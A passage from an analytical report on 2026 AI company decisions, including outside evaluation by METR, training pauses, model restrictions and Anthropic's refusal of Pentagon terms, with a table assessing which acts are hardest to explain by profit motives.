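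An earlier METR project shows how useful such access is. Anthropic let METR study its internal data and interview its researchers. Two weeks before the listing, while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, METR published its finding that Anthropic's development had sped up. The finding embarrassed him, though investors may have welcomed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the details could show others how to go faster.

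OpenAI announced its own outside evaluators in November, on the day California sued it. On 12 September, before California served its subpoena, Altman had already promised to admit evaluators, so the lawsuit doesn't explain the promise. The announcement may still have been timed as damage control, since OpenAI had known about the state's investigation for weeks.

### Which acts are hardest to explain by profit

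The table leaves out Anthropic's suspension of its best models in June, because the government ordered it.

| Act in 2026 | Known cost | Before outside pressure? | Would a profit-seeker have done it? | Could outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million, with billions more at risk | Yes, and it resisted pressure to give in | Probably not | Yes |
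| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Lost sales; up to $100 million in free use | Yes | Possibly | Mostly |
| OpenAI pauses training in August | Two weeks of some training | No | Probably | Little |
| Anthropic suspends tests and some training | Several weeks of some training | No | Probably | Little |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | 11 days | No | Probably | Partly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Delayed sales, amount unknown | No | Possibly | The delay, but not the test results |
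| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | No | Probably | The limits, but not the reason |
| OpenAI decides not to list | Delayed access to capital | No | Possibly | The decision, but not the reason |
| Anthropic admits METR's staff | Staff time and some secrecy | No | Possibly | Yes, through what METR publishes |
| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks; more than 100 staff reassigned | No, though no incident prompted it | Possibly not | Partly, through METR |
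| Anthropic pauses general releases | Delayed sales, amount unknown | No | Possibly | The delay, but not the reason |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Probably small | No | Possibly | Partly, through METR |

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the hardest of these decisions to explain by profit alone, followed by its six-week training delay and its restriction of Mythos Preview. That all three were Anthropic's decisions doesn't prove OpenAI's leaders are less sincere. After the attack on Hugging Face, caution was in OpenAI's interest whatever its leaders believed, so even a sincere pause could reveal little about them. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is OpenAI's best evidence of good faith, and that evidence grows stronger the longer the company keeps the model off the market while competitors release theirs.
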